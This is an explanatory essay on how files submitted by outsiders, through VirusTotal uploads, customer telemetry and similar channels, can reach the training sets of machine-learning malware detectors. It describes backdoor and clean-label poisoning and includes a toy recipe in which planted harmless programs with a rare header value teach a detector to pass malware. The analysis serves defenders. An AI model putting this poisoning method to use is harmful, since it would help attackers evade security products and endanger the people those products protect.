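# How attacker-supplied files reach the training data of malware detectors

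## How a malware detector gets its training files

A malware detector is a program that checks whether a file is harmful. Early detectors compared each file with a list of signatures, short rules that analysts wrote by hand to match known malicious files. Many current products also use a machine learning model. To build one, engineers collect many files, label each one malicious or benign, and run a training algorithm that searches for combinations of file properties that separate the two groups. The security company, or vendor, then runs the model on customers' machines or its own servers to classify files that no analyst has seen.

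Most of a malware detector's training files come from outside the vendor that builds it. Criminals write the malicious ones, and vendors collect them through channels open to almost anyone, such as public scanning sites, customers' computers and decoy machines. Someone who wants to influence a detector can therefore send files to its vendor. Whether those files affect the detector depends on how the vendor processes them before training, and vendors discard many of the files they receive.

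### One file's path through the pipeline

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), by two Microsoft researchers, gives an unusually candid account of the system their company ran at the time. Customers and the rest of the industry sent in samples (single files collected for analysis), some automatically and some on request. These went into a corpus, the vendor's standing store of files, alongside reputation records, earlier verdicts and telemetry, which is the data that installed products send back. Software then examined each sample using static analysis, which reads a file without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records its behaviour. This step also used other vendors' verdicts and patterns supplied by human analysts. An automatic classifier combined all this with the file's reputation and assigned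 a verdict and a malware family. A generator wrote a signature, a release process validated it, and incoming telemetry showed whether the signature was flagging harmless files.

The diagram has no separate stage for training a model, and the pipeline's main product was a signature. OPSWAT's *Continuous Threat Intelligence Pipeline* describes a current system that produces a model instead. OPSWAT, which sells file-scanning products to companies, collects malicious and benign samples and removes duplicates by comparing hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). It labels the remaining samples using static features, sandbox runs, a consensus of malware verdicts and threat intelligence. It then trains a candidate model on the labeled samples and tests it on files held back from training and on a benchmark for false positives (harmless files that the detector flags as malicious).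 OPSWAT releases the candidates that pass to customers, monitors the released models and refreshes the data. It says that the samples come from "trusted intelligence, research, and controlled repositories", which leaves open how many were first uploaded by strangers.

Neither company gives quantities. The best guide to those is *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a research benchmark that one author helped build while working at the vendor CrowdStrike. *EMBER2024* documents each step in turning uploads to VirusTotal into a training set. VirusTotal, a multi-scanner, runs every uploaded file through about 70 antivirus engines and reports what each one found.

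Joyce and colleagues collect files that are new to VirusTotal and label them using the verdicts of its antivirus engines. They fetch the verdicts within a day of a file's arrival and again 90 or more days later, since vendors update their engines in the meantime. A file is labeled benign if no engine flags it in a scan at least 30 days after its arrival, and malicious if five or more engines with no known business ties to each other flag it. They discard anything in between. The researchers then group the remaining files by week, format and label, and draw from each group at random, skipping very large files and any file that closely resembles one they have already drawn from that week. They stop at a quota, which for 32-bit Windows programs is 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign files a week. The quotas for all six formats add up to 50,500 files a week. The first 52 weeks, about 2.6 million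 files, form the training set, and the next 12 weeks form the test set.

*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025), written by VirusTotal staff, puts the site's intake at more than two million samples a day. At that rate, EMBER2024 kept less than 0.4% of what arrived. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and EMBER2024's quotas suited a research project. Vendors train on far more. Microsoft says one of its models may use about 100 million rows of data in an average training cycle, though the page is undated and still uses the older product name Defender ATP.

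### Why vendors automate, and why they retrain

Batchelder and Jia gave the volume of malware and its short life as reasons for automation, and both still hold. Kaspersky's 2021 white paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* reports hundreds of thousands of samples arriving every day. According to Quintero and colleagues, human analysts at large operations took apart fewer than 1% of new files. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a campaign that hit its first target at 12:46 a.m. and tried to infect over a thousand more within half an hour, too fast for a rule finished by an analyst the next morning to be of much use.

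Even with automation, vendors cannot label everything. Trend Micro's *Naming the Unknown* reports on 3 million software downloads over seven months, and the company could label less than 17% of them by traditional means. The files that get a clear label are probably the more common ones.

Detectors need retraining because a model fits the files of its training period, and the files in circulation change. The field calls this problem concept drift. Kaspersky says that malware authors rewrite their programs to escape detection, and that thousands of software companies keep publishing harmless programs unlike any in the training set. Its white paper shows a simple test model's detection rate falling over the eleven months after training. Microsoft says it trains its Defender models daily on the latest data.

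Frequent retraining gives an outsider's newly submitted file many chances to enter a model soon. It may also remove the file later, if the vendor drops older data as it adds new data, but the vendors' accounts give no figure for how long a file stays in. Using fresh files also makes it harder to get reliable labels. Joyce and colleagues could wait three months for the engines' verdicts to settle, but a vendor that trains every day on the newest files cannot wait that long for all of them.

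### Who assigns the labels

Much of the industry starts with files labelled by other companies' antivirus engines. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical pipeline that begins with bulk purchases of labelled files from platforms where anyone can submit samples. The vendor may add a small set of files it has vetted itself. Two of the researchers worked at the vendor FireEye at the time, which gives this general description some weight, but the paper does not document any one company's practice.

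Human analysts label the hard cases, and models are also trained on their work. CrowdStrike's *From Data to Deployment* says the company retrains frequently, partly to capture detections that its analysts generated.

Software between the engines and the analysts spreads labels from known files to unknown ones. Kaspersky groups incoming files by similarity. If a group contains both labeled and unknown files, other algorithms check how close the unknown files are to the rest and label many of them automatically. Analysts see the groups of entirely unknown files and some of the mixed groups. Kaspersky also runs a large model in its laboratory, trained on sandbox logs and other data too resource-intensive to collect on a customer's machine. This model labels a pool of unknown files, which Kaspersky adds to the training set of the small model that it ships. A file can therefore enter that training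 set without being classified by an engine or a person, which would not happen under the EMBER2024 rules.

Language models are the newest source of verdicts. VirusTotal announced its system, Code Insight, in 2023 and at first used it on small scripts (*Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows*, 2025). By late 2025 it could also handle compiled programs. Software extracts the most informative parts of the file, and Google's Gemini model uses them to write a summary and a verdict. Quintero and colleagues ran Code Insight on all 9,981 new Apple binaries that reached VirusTotal on 18 October 2025. One or more conventional engines flagged 67 of them, and Code Insight flagged 164. Manual review found that 30 of the engines' detections were false positives by Microsoft's engine. Code Insight also made mistakes, including a malicious verdict on a harmless component of a programming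 tool.

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype in which a language model uses decompilers and other analysis tools to examine a program function by function. The model builds a chain of evidence, which a second tool checks before the system gives its verdict. Microsoft tested the prototype on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious, but it found only 26% of the malware in the set.

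Microsoft does not say that it trains detectors on these verdicts, either in that announcement or on the project's home page, *Project Ire*, which describes a plan to ship the system inside the Defender organisation "for threat detection and software classification". Quintero and colleagues do not mention training either, but they do show a verdict changing a product in another way. VirusTotal reported the 30 false positives, and Microsoft reviewed them and updated its signatures on 31 October. Since Kaspersky already trains one model on another model's labels, training on a language model's labels would be a small technical step, but it could put malware in the benign class. On files as hard as those in Microsoft's test, a vendor that treated everything Project Ire did not flag as goodware (the harmless files that make up the benign class) would mislabel about three quarters of the malware.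 In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst at the vendor G DATA complains of machine-written reports that look convincing but are full of errors.

### Attacker-made files and crafted files

Criminals made nearly all the malware in any vendor's corpus, almost always to infect machines rather than to influence training. The files entered the corpus because someone caught them, but they still shape what a detector learns. In EMBER2024, twelve malware families account for 34% of the malicious files, so the traits of those families heavily influence any model trained on the set. Vendors want such files because they are ordinary data about the threat.

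Unlike ordinary malware, a crafted file is made to act on a vendor's automated systems, and it may never infect anybody. Batchelder and Jia reported that Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files and suspect telemetry reports every month in 2013. That is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of samples a day that Kaspersky later described. So although attackers supply most of the malware class, that gives almost no indication of how much of it is an attack on the model.

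Someone who crafts such files may want one of two results, which *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls evasion and defamation. Evasion means the detector lets harmful files pass, while defamation means it blocks harmless ones, which hurts the company that publishes those files and the customers who rely on them.

Poisoning means placing data in a training set to change what the model learns. The United States standards institute, NIST (2025), separates attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks aimed at particular files. The first kind is usually easy to notice because the model's accuracy drops. Backdoor poisoning is the second kind. The attacker trains the model to misclassify any file that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, without changing how it classifies other files. Severi and colleagues define the ideal result as follows.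 Let F be the model trained on clean data and F_b the backdoored model, where 1 means malicious and 0 means benign. For an ordinary file x, F_b(x) = F(x). For a malicious file x′ that carries the trigger, F(x′) = 1 but F_b(x′) = 0.

An attacker who uploads files to a public scanner cannot choose their labels. In this kind of attack, called clean-label poisoning, each planted file carries whatever label the normal process gives it. NIST uses malware classification as its example. The attacker's lack of control over labels is not a strong protection, as a toy case with invented numbers shows.

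Suppose a detector is trained on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious programs. One field in the file header has no effect on how a program runs, and almost every program has the same value there. An attacker submits 30 harmless programs with a rare value in that field. The engines correctly find nothing wrong with them, and the vendor adds them to the benign class. The rare value now occurs in 30 harmless programs and no malicious ones, so the training algorithm may well treat it as a sign that a program is harmless. Later the attacker releases malware with the same value, and if the model gives that value enough weight, the detector lets the malware through. Every file in the training set is correctly labeled, including the planted ones, which make up about 1.5% of the set. This fraction is called the poisoning rate, and experiments are needed to find how low it can be in realistic models.

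Yang and colleagues study an attacker who still has no access to the labels but alters a file so that the engines misclassify it. The normal labeling process then produces a false label, which passes to anyone who trains on the engines' verdicts.

### Misleading a model and misleading signature automation

Signature automation is software that writes detection rules from incoming samples without human review. It is also vulnerable to crafted files, and people often call attacks on it poisoning. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Signature automation and model training fail differently, so a discussion of training data needs to treat them separately.

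A signature generator can write a rule from one file or a handful. A single crafted file that resembles a harmless program in the right way may be enough to make a product block that program, and the damage can follow within a day. This happened in three false detections at Microsoft that Jia and Batchelder, in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, traced to poisoned systems. The vendor can also repair the problem quickly by withdrawing the rule. A trained model draws on millions of files at once, so one file usually has little effect on it. An attacker needs a group of files that share a pattern, and has to wait for the next training run. If the attack works, the vendor has no single rule to withdraw, and has to find the planted files, or at least their shared pattern, and train the model again.

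If a vendor labels its training files using another vendor's verdicts, a false signature at the other vendor could become a false label in the training set. However, a rule like EMBER2024's five-engine threshold would drop a file that only one engine flagged.

### Received, trained on, changed

Claims about poisoned detectors tend to slide between three statements that need different evidence.

The weakest claim about a submitted file is that the vendor received it. An upload record, or a sign that the file later ran in the vendor's sandbox, can establish this. If the vendor's product starts to detect the file, the vendor has evidently done something with it, but it may have added a signature rather than retrained a model.

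A submitted file enters a training set only if it gets a usable label, is not removed as a duplicate and is selected during sampling. The share of submitted files that meet all three conditions is the pass rate. Only the vendor can directly observe this rate for a commercial detector.

Showing that the file changed a model is harder still, even for the vendor. The direct test is to train the model twice, with and without the suspect files, and compare the verdicts. The usual checks before release are a poor substitute. OPSWAT's test on held-back files would detect a drop in accuracy, but a model with a working backdoor classifies every file without the trigger normally. If some of the planted files end up in the held-back set, they are labeled benign there too, so the test counts the model's benign verdicts on them as correct.

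## Public scanners and sandboxes: what their documents say

Uploading a file to VirusTotal can give dozens of security vendors access to it. VirusTotal and its owner, Google, explain in public documents who may receive the file and what the recipients may do with it. These documents are good evidence that vendors receive outsiders' files, but weaker evidence that vendors train on them, because a vendor may have permission to train on a file and never do so.

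### From upload to vendor

According to its guide for new users, VirusTotal began as an exchange. Anyone could submit a suspicious file and get back a report from several antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies got new malware samples.

According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can submit a file through the website, a desktop program, a browser extension or a programming interface that accepts files from a script. The document describes no approval step or identity check. VirusTotal shares basic results with the submitter and with the partners whose tools examined the file, and says the partners use these results to improve their own systems.

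VirusTotal may also give paying customers the file itself. They can search the collection by detailed criteria, download the files they find, and hunt for new threats with rules written in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files.

Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms* provide the legal basis for sharing uploaded files. The version in force in August 2026 covers both free and paying users. Anyone who uploads a file agrees that Google may analyse it and share it with "Security Partners" to improve Google's products and theirs. The terms define these partners as antivirus, scanning, sandbox and other security companies, but the definition is worded loosely enough to include members of the public who contribute files. The uploader also confirms that they have the right to share the file, and grants Google and those it works with a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, modify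 and distribute it.

Google accepts no obligation to monitor uploads, although it may do so to detect fraud, and it may remove any file without notice. It warns customers that the content includes live malware and comes from sources that "may include known threat actors". It gives no warranty, so a recipient that wants clean training data has to do its own filtering.

VirusTotal's older documents are more specific about who got which files. Under its *Historic Privacy Policy* (2022), since replaced, a file flagged by at least one partner's engine went to every partner whose engine had not flagged it. The aim was to close gaps in protection, but a single mistaken detection would have sent a harmless file to those partners. VirusTotal also told users in its *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) that it shared each sample with its partners immediately. Google's current terms permit sharing without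 committing to a schedule or a rule, so it is unclear how much of the old practice survives.

Under the rule about missed files, VirusTotal would not have forwarded the 30 harmless programs in the toy case above, because no engine flags them. They could still have reached vendors, because under the same policy VirusTotal stored uploads and shared them with its partners more generally. Delivery to vendors is better documented for files that look malicious than for files meant to end up in the benign class.

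A file is hard to recall once other companies have copies. Someone who uploads a confidential file by accident has to report it through VirusTotal's contact form. Under the current terms, Google Cloud generally keeps contributed files unless they are illegal, violate someone's rights, serve a malicious purpose or break the agreement. A file planted to mislead a detector would presumably qualify for removal if Google recognised it, but removing it from VirusTotal would not remove it from any vendor's corpus.

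VirusTotal's 2021 terms forbade users to "bait any actor in the anti-malware space", which closely fits files meant to mislead a vendor. Google's current section on VirusTotal has no such line, but it limits use of the service to detecting and preventing threats, which seems to rule out uploading those files. Either clause gives the operator grounds to act against a user, but does little to stop someone whose identity nobody checks.

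Outsiders can also influence what recipients believe about a file. VirusTotal lets users comment on files and vote on whether they are harmful, which it presents as a way to identify false positives. It does not say whether any vendor uses the votes as training labels.

### Who may train on the files

A company that can download a file from VirusTotal does not automatically have the right to train a commercial detector on it. The current terms vary by type of recipient, and customers who bought VirusTotal from Chronicle, the Google-affiliated company that used to sell it, remain under their older contracts. Those contracts, which VirusTotal calls enterprise terms, let a customer use samples to research and improve "its security products, services, and systems" in order to protect its own business.

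| Recipient | Permitted use | Training a detector for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Security partners | Improving their products and services | Fits this purpose, though Google does not mention training |
| Ordinary paying customers | Protecting their own staff, data and systems | Outside the permitted use |
| Integration customers, who pay to use VirusTotal data in products they sell | Enhancing those products | Forbidden, along with training any other AI model |
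| Customers with older enterprise contracts | Improving their security products to protect their own business | Unclear |

Google Cloud's ban on training by integration customers covers all data they can retrieve from the service, not just files. That would include the antivirus verdicts that other companies use as labels. The terms for ordinary customers contain no explicit ban on training, so such a customer could perhaps train a model for its own defence. When the subscription ends, the customer must delete all the content and stop using products that incorporate that content. Google does not say whether a trained model incorporates the files it learned from.

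A vendor that trains a commercial detector on VirusTotal files today therefore probably does so as a partner, under an older contract or under an individual agreement. In its 2022 policy, VirusTotal said its contracts limited partners to internal security purposes, including improving their antivirus engines. Many antivirus products now include trained models, so training would fit that description. But this is an inference from general wording, and it does not show that any particular partner trains on the files.

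In 2016 VirusTotal began to require companies that scan files to contribute their own engines before they could receive other engines' verdicts. Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security’s ‘Old Guard’ And New Generation* reported that an analyst at the vendor Bitdefender welcomed the change, while an executive at ThreatConnect, another security company, attributed it to a clash between old and new vendors. Under the rule, a newer company that wanted to label its training files with other engines' verdicts first had to add its own engine to the site.

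Google Cloud says it will not train generative AI or machine learning models on "Customer Data" without the customer's permission. Under the same terms, files uploaded to VirusTotal are not Customer Data, so this clause does not stop Google from training on them, though this is not evidence that Google does.

### What recipients learn about the submitter

VirusTotal has offered some help to vendors who worry about planted files and want to know which files came from the same source. Under the 2022 policy, it generated a "non-personal identifier" for each submission and shared it in ciphered form, so that recipients could connect uploads without learning who had made them. VirusTotal said this made patterns in malware submissions easier to detect and made it harder for criminals to use the site to improve their malware. Partners and customers also received the submitter's city and country.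 VirusTotal logged the submitter's internet address and browser too, but did not list these among the details it shared.

The identifier is probably still in use. In February 2026, VirusTotal's *Informativa sulla privacy per VT4Browsers + Google TI*, the privacy policy for its browser extension, still described it in almost the same words. However, the general privacy notice that Google Cloud brought into effect in April 2024 lists the kinds of personal information it collects but does not include the identifier, possibly because VirusTotal does not regard it as personal information.

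According to a 2018 brochure, paying VirusTotal customers could see when a file first and last appeared, how many times people had submitted it, under what file names, from which countries and through which interface, together with the ciphered identifier. VirusTotal counted almost three million distinct sources of files in the preceding year.

With this information a vendor could group files by source before training. In the toy case, all 30 programs with the rare header value would look suspicious if they came from one submitter, even though each looks harmless on its own. The vendor could also limit the number of files from each source. A limit of five would reduce the planted share of that training set from about 1.5% to about 0.25%. If an analyst later found one planted file, they could use the identifier to look for others from the same source.

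A strict limit on the number of files per source would also discard good samples, because VirusTotal accepts submissions from scripts, and a source that sends thousands of files may be a security company with useful data. VirusTotal does not explain how it assigns the identifier, and a recipient cannot assume that one identifier means one person. An attacker who spreads files across several sources would weaken the signal. The documents do not show that any vendor uses the identifier to select training data, and the selection rules for EMBER2024, the research dataset described above, do not depend on who sent a file.

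Only Google could connect an upload to an internet address, and perhaps only for a limited time. Google Cloud says it keeps most kinds of personal information for up to 180 days, and some for longer, sometimes more than a year, to prevent fraud and abuse or for other business needs. If a vendor discovers a backdoor two years after the upload, the connection records may be gone.

### Uploads that stay private

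VirusTotal also sells *Private Scanning*, a service for files that a company does not want to share. The customer uploads the file through a separate form. VirusTotal runs all the analysis on its own infrastructure, shows the report only within the customer's organisation, and usually deletes both file and report after 24 hours, though the customer can choose another period. The analysis includes sandbox runs and a search for similar files in the public collection, but no antivirus verdicts. The lack of verdicts fits the 2022 policy, which explained that VirusTotal had to share samples with its partners to get verdicts from them.

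A file uploaded only to Private Scanning is never shared with other vendors, so an attacker cannot plant training data this way. Anyone with a copy can end this protection by uploading the file to the standard service.

Private Scanning may also change what the public collection contains. If the private analysis suggests that a file is malicious, VirusTotal encourages the customer to upload it to the standard service to warn others. Customers who follow this advice share their malicious files but keep their harmless ones private. The public collection therefore probably underrepresents the in-house software that companies run, which makes it a poorer source for the benign class. VirusTotal does not publish how many files go through Private Scanning, so the size of this effect is unknown and may be small.

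The file-analysis service Malcore says in its *Privacy Policy* that it keeps uploaded malware samples for no more than 24 hours and then permanently deletes them. Users can opt out of having their samples used in "hunting" systems, which suggests that Malcore uses them there by default until it deletes them. Anyone collecting training data from such a service would have to copy files within a day, and would have to store those copies to scan them again after vendors had updated their engines.

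Google also receives files through Mandiant, its incident-response and threat-intelligence business. Some Mandiant products let customers submit malware, which Google Cloud reserves the right to use, analyse and share to improve the products it provides to customers. Because these customers have contracts, Google has a much better idea of who sent a file than it does with a free upload to VirusTotal. But the customer may have received the file from an attacker, and the customer's identity doesn't show who made it or why.

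### From permission to a training set

Research provides the clearest proof that uploads can end up in training data. EMBER2024 consists of files submitted to VirusTotal, and a stranger's harmless program could enter its benign class if it met the same selection rules as any other file. Anyone who trains a model on EMBER2024 is therefore using files from submitters whom the dataset's builders did not need to identify.

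Outsiders can no longer add files to EMBER2024, because its 64 weeks of collection are over. A vendor that keeps retraining on new uploads is more exposed to such additions, but it may also filter more strictly than the researchers did, since it can draw on its own analysts and data from its customers.

The evidence for commercial detectors is less direct. In 2020, Severi and colleagues gave a general account of vendors buying labelled files in bulk from open platforms. Google's current restrictions on paying customers may have changed what vendors can do since then.

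A vendor could clear up much of this by publishing how many of its training files it first obtained from VirusTotal, but none of the vendor accounts described so far includes that figure. A vendor that took no files from VirusTotal could still end up with the same ones, because a program that someone uploads there may also be running on the computers of that vendor's customers.

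## Files and signals from customers' machines

An antivirus product protects the computer it runs on and collects data for the company that makes it. When the product finds a file it cannot classify, it may query the vendor's servers and then send them a copy. Someone who runs the product may therefore get a file to the vendor without using a public site like VirusTotal. The product also reports facts about files, such as where they came from, and vendors combine reports from millions of computers to decide which files to trust.

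### What happens to an unknown file

According to Microsoft, Defender, the antivirus product built into Windows, first checks a file on the computer using small machine learning models, behaviour analysis and general detection rules. If the result is unclear, it sends metadata to Microsoft's cloud service. The metadata can include hashes of the file and its parts, its size, its publisher, the web address it came from, the process that started it and the system changes it made. Microsoft says the service can often reach a verdict from metadata within milliseconds. Depending on the case, Defender keeps the file closed until the verdict arrives or lets it open in the meantime.

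If the metadata is not enough for a verdict, the cloud service can request the file itself. The customer's settings determine whether Defender sends it, asks the user first or sends nothing. Microsoft can then scan the file, run it and apply more machine learning models to it. Defender blocks or releases the file based on the verdict.

Microsoft receives a file's metadata before the file itself, so it has little reason to request a file it already knows. It mostly needs copies of files that are new and unclear, and a file an attacker has just made is new.

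Organisations that use the business version, Defender for Endpoint, can also send files after an alert. Automated investigations may collect suspicious files from employees' computers. Security staff can also fetch a file from a computer through Microsoft's management site, unless the organisation changes the default setting.

### Default settings and stated uses

Other vendors run similar services with different defaults. ESET's *Cloud-based protection* describes LiveGrid, which compares files with cloud lists of good and bad files and can send samples to ESET's laboratory. Kaspersky's service is Kaspersky Security Network (KSN).

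| Service | What the product sends by default | What the customer can change | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Metadata on unclear files, and program files when the cloud service requests them | Ask every time, send all requested files, or send no files | Reaching a verdict |
| ESET LiveGrid | Detected and suspicious files up to 64 MB, except common document types | Exclude more file types, or turn submission off | Analysis and better detection in future |
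| Kaspersky Security Network | Varies by product; the customer first accepts a data statement | Decline the statement, or turn off the extended mode that can send files | Identifying new threats and improving the product |

Microsoft calls Defender's default setting for sending files "Send safe samples automatically". Here "safe" means that the file type does not usually contain personal information, so the category includes .exe and .dll files, which are common formats for Windows malware. Defender asks the user before sending a file that probably contains personal information. Customers who refuse to send any files still send metadata about detections.

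By default, ESET's antivirus product, NOD32, submits confirmed malware and also undetected files that came close to a detection or whose behavior was unclear. Customers can also submit files manually.

The KSN entry combines documents for several products, some of them old. In the basic mode, Kaspersky receives data such as the names of detected threats and the web addresses the product checks. In the extended mode, it may also receive files, or parts of files, that intruders could use to harm the device. An older Kaspersky product for virtual machines had the extended mode on by default. The purposes in the table come from Kaspersky's *About data provided (other regions)* (2024), which covers a consumer product.

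In these documents, none of the three companies tells customers that their files will train its models. ESET's aim of improving future detection could include training, but it could equally mean that an analyst writes a signature. Kaspersky says that KSN uses machine learning to help determine whether a program is safe, but not what data its models were trained on. Microsoft trains Defender's models daily on fresh data, and customers' computers would be a natural source, but it is an inference that the data comes from them.

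Microsoft's promises about storage could also affect training. The company treats samples as customer data and honours the retention choices an organisation made when it joined the service, whereas people who upload files to VirusTotal grant Google a perpetual licence. A vendor that deletes a customer's file on schedule can't use it to train later models, although a model already trained on it might remain in use.

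The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025) reports what data 14 business security products actually sent in laboratory tests. Researchers installed each product with a typical configuration, ran and scanned clean and malicious files, and recorded the network traffic. All 14 products sent the names and locations of malicious files, and at least 12 sent hashes. Only the products from Bitdefender, Check Point and WithSecure uploaded the malicious files themselves.

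The other 11 may still upload files at times. The researchers could not decrypt some products' traffic, and they warn that failing to observe an upload does not prove that a product sent nothing. The vendors may also have known the test malware already and so had no need for another copy.

Six products, including Microsoft's, also sent the names, locations and hashes of clean programs. WithSecure's product uploaded a file while the researchers were running clean programs, and Check Point's uploaded a clean spreadsheet that the researchers had downloaded. Kaspersky's *Provision of information (Non European Union)*, which covers an older product, lists trusted programs among the files that the company may collect to prevent or investigate incidents.

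So this channel can deliver goodware, but the documents describe the delivery of suspicious files much more clearly. Many products would probably look up the hashes of the 30 harmless programs in the toy case. Whether the vendors would then ask for the files depends on how unclear the programs looked, and no vendor publishes its rule for requesting files.

### Signals about a file

An outsider can also affect a vendor's assessment of a file through the data that computers send about it. In a conference talk, Seshadri (2009) described a system built by Symantec, the company behind Norton antivirus, that based a file's reputation on the people who used it and ignored its contents. The system used the number of computers that had the file (its prevalence), its age, its origin and the kinds of users who had adopted it. More than 35 million users were sending data at the time. For each file, the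 system produced a good or bad rating, a confidence level and a period for which the rating remained valid.

*Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes how Symantec scored files using a graph. The graph has a point for every file and every computer, and a line wherever a computer has reported a file. An algorithm called belief propagation passes estimates along the lines, so a file's score depends on the computers that hold it, and each computer's score depends on its other files. Chau and colleagues tested it on a graph with a billion points. A later Symantec system, described in *Guilt by Association*, classifies an unknown file by its relations with files already known to be good or bad. Its data covered 119 million computers and 10.1 billion files.

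Reputation can change a verdict without any retraining. Microsoft offers organisations an optional rule that blocks a program unless it is common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. According to Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction FAQ*, this rule can block an ordinary business program after an update, because the new version may need time to build a reputation. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* describes another rule, which targets ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files for payment) but does not block files that are common enough.

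ESET also counts a program's users, and its *Running processes* explains that customers can see this count and how long ago ESET first discovered the program. ESET's product does not scan programs on the company's list of clean software. A high user count does not necessarily put a program on that list, because ESET calculates risk levels with rules about a file's characteristics.

The same kind of signal can determine which files analysts examine. AVG, another antivirus company, sends human analysts the files that its automatic system cannot classify, ranked by severity and by the number of users they might harm. Analysts therefore examine a file that seems to affect many people sooner than a file on one computer, and may give it a reliable label sooner.

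These signals become a training problem if a vendor uses reputation to label files or trains a model on the reports themselves. Microsoft researchers Stokes, Platt and colleagues (2012) trained a classifier on telemetry reports to predict whether unknown files were malicious, in *Scalable Telemetry Classification for Automated Malware Detection*. Their study covered 26.7 million files in reports from 50 million computers. A classifier like this learns from descriptions of files, so false reports could enter its training data even if the vendor never received the files.

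Once a vendor has a copy of a file, it can compute the hash and run the program itself. It has a harder time confirming where a particular computer got the file or what else was happening on that computer, because it depends on the computer's own report for those facts.

### Who can become a customer

Almost anyone can take part, because all current editions of Windows include Defender. Products that require a paid licence cost an attacker money for each planted computer, or at least for each licence. But ESET and Kaspersky present their licences and data statements as conditions of service, not as a check on whether a customer's files are fit for training.

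Vendors collect information that could show which files came from the same source. Kaspersky's consumer product sends a device identifier, and also a user identifier once the customer has signed in to Kaspersky's website. In the laboratory tests for the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce, every product sent the computer's name and the Windows username. The products from ESET, Trend Micro and WithSecure also sent the device's serial number.

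Like VirusTotal's ciphered identifier, these details would let a vendor limit how many training files it takes from each source, but the vendors do not say whether they do this. The report for the chamber gives more ordinary reasons for collecting them, such as managing devices and licences.

Device identifiers also have errors. In the data behind *Guilt by Association*, Symantec identified computers by the serial number of their Norton product. Reinstalling the product could change the number, and a customer could carry one number from an old computer to a new one. *Guilt by Association* calls the method "adequate but imperfect". Such errors would matter little in a count of millions, but a count of two or three could be wrong by half or more.

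Microsoft's prevalence standard is the clearest documented limit on what an attacker can achieve with a few computers. Microsoft sets it using data from around the world, and customers cannot change it. Microsoft gives no numbers for the standard, which makes it harder to game but also prevents outsiders from estimating how many computers an attacker would need.

The vendors say little in their customer guides about how they look for computers that send misleading reports, but they may well look for them anyway. Microsoft was doing so in 2013, when Batchelder and Jia counted suspect telemetry reports.

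### One computer among millions

Telemetry about a common file is much harder to influence than public uploads, because a planted computer is only one among millions. If n ordinary computers and k planted ones report the file, the planted computers supply k/(k + n) of the reports. With a million ordinary computers and ten planted ones, that is about 0.001%, which would hardly move any reputation score.

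*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) found that one vendor's telemetry covered 17 times as many files as VirusTotal's feed in the same month. If a vendor picked training files at random from everything its customers' computers reported, this volume would also give each planted file only a small chance of selection. But telemetry often contains only a file's hash, which leaves the vendor without the contents to train on.

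For most files, however, n is tiny. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied billions of program files from 100 million computers over a year and found that 94% were on a single computer. Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011) studied 20.7 million computers that had run a Microsoft tool for people considering a Windows upgrade, and more than half of the files appeared on only one. The two groups collected their data differently, which may explain the gap.

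A file that an attacker has just made has no ordinary holders, so n is zero in the formula and the attacker's computers supply all the reports. The size of the vendor's customer base makes no difference until someone else gets the file.

Even so, controlling all the reports about a rare file gives an attacker limited power. If one computer reports a new file truthfully, the vendor learns only that the file is new and that one computer has it, and neither is a reason to trust the file. Microsoft's optional rule would normally block the program unless Microsoft trusted it for another reason, such as its similarity to an earlier version. To make the file look popular, the attacker would need reports from many computers, so the argument from numbers does hold for prevalence.

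Relying on reports from many computers works less well for other signals. A single computer can report where a file came from, which process started it and which other files were present. If the vendor uses these facts to judge a rare file, it has no second report to compare them with. Relying on many reports also offers no protection against someone who only wants the vendor to receive a file, since one computer is enough to send it.

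A vendor that responded by ignoring rare files would miss a lot of malware. Some malware is polymorphic, meaning it changes its own code so that different victims receive different files, and many of those files appear only once. Symantec's *Reputation Based Security* advertised that its system could identify threats that affected "just a handful of users".

Treating rare files as harmless by default would also be dangerous. Among files that each appeared on only one computer, Li and colleagues found 80 benign files for every malicious one. A vendor that labelled all such files benign would be right almost 99% of the time, but for every billion files it labelled, about 12 million malicious ones would enter the benign class without an attacker having to fool anyone.

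A more cautious vendor would leave unclear files out of training, which would also make it harder for planted files to get in. But Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail* reports that most of the software downloads in its study still had no clear label two years after they first appeared. More than 69% of the computers studied had downloaded at least one such file, so a detector trained only on clearly labelled files could be weak on software that most customers encounter.

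Vendors can get more evidence by grouping similar files. Two copies of a program that differ by one byte have different ordinary hashes, so a vendor counting files by those hashes would record two rare files. Microsoft's metadata also includes hashes designed to match similar files, and its cloud service can often recognise a new version of a program from earlier ones. The vendor can then assess a rare file using reports from many other computers about similar files. If all of those files came from the same attacker, the vendor would have more files but still no independent reports.

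## Honeypots, crawlers and exchange between vendors

Security vendors also collect malware with honeypots and web crawlers, and exchange it with each other. A honeypot's operator has a first-hand record of how each file arrived, but usually leaves out much of that record when sharing the file with another company.

### Traps and crawlers

A honeypot is a decoy computer, or a program that imitates one, that its operator deliberately leaves open to attack over the internet. It has no legitimate users, so every file it collects comes from an attacker.

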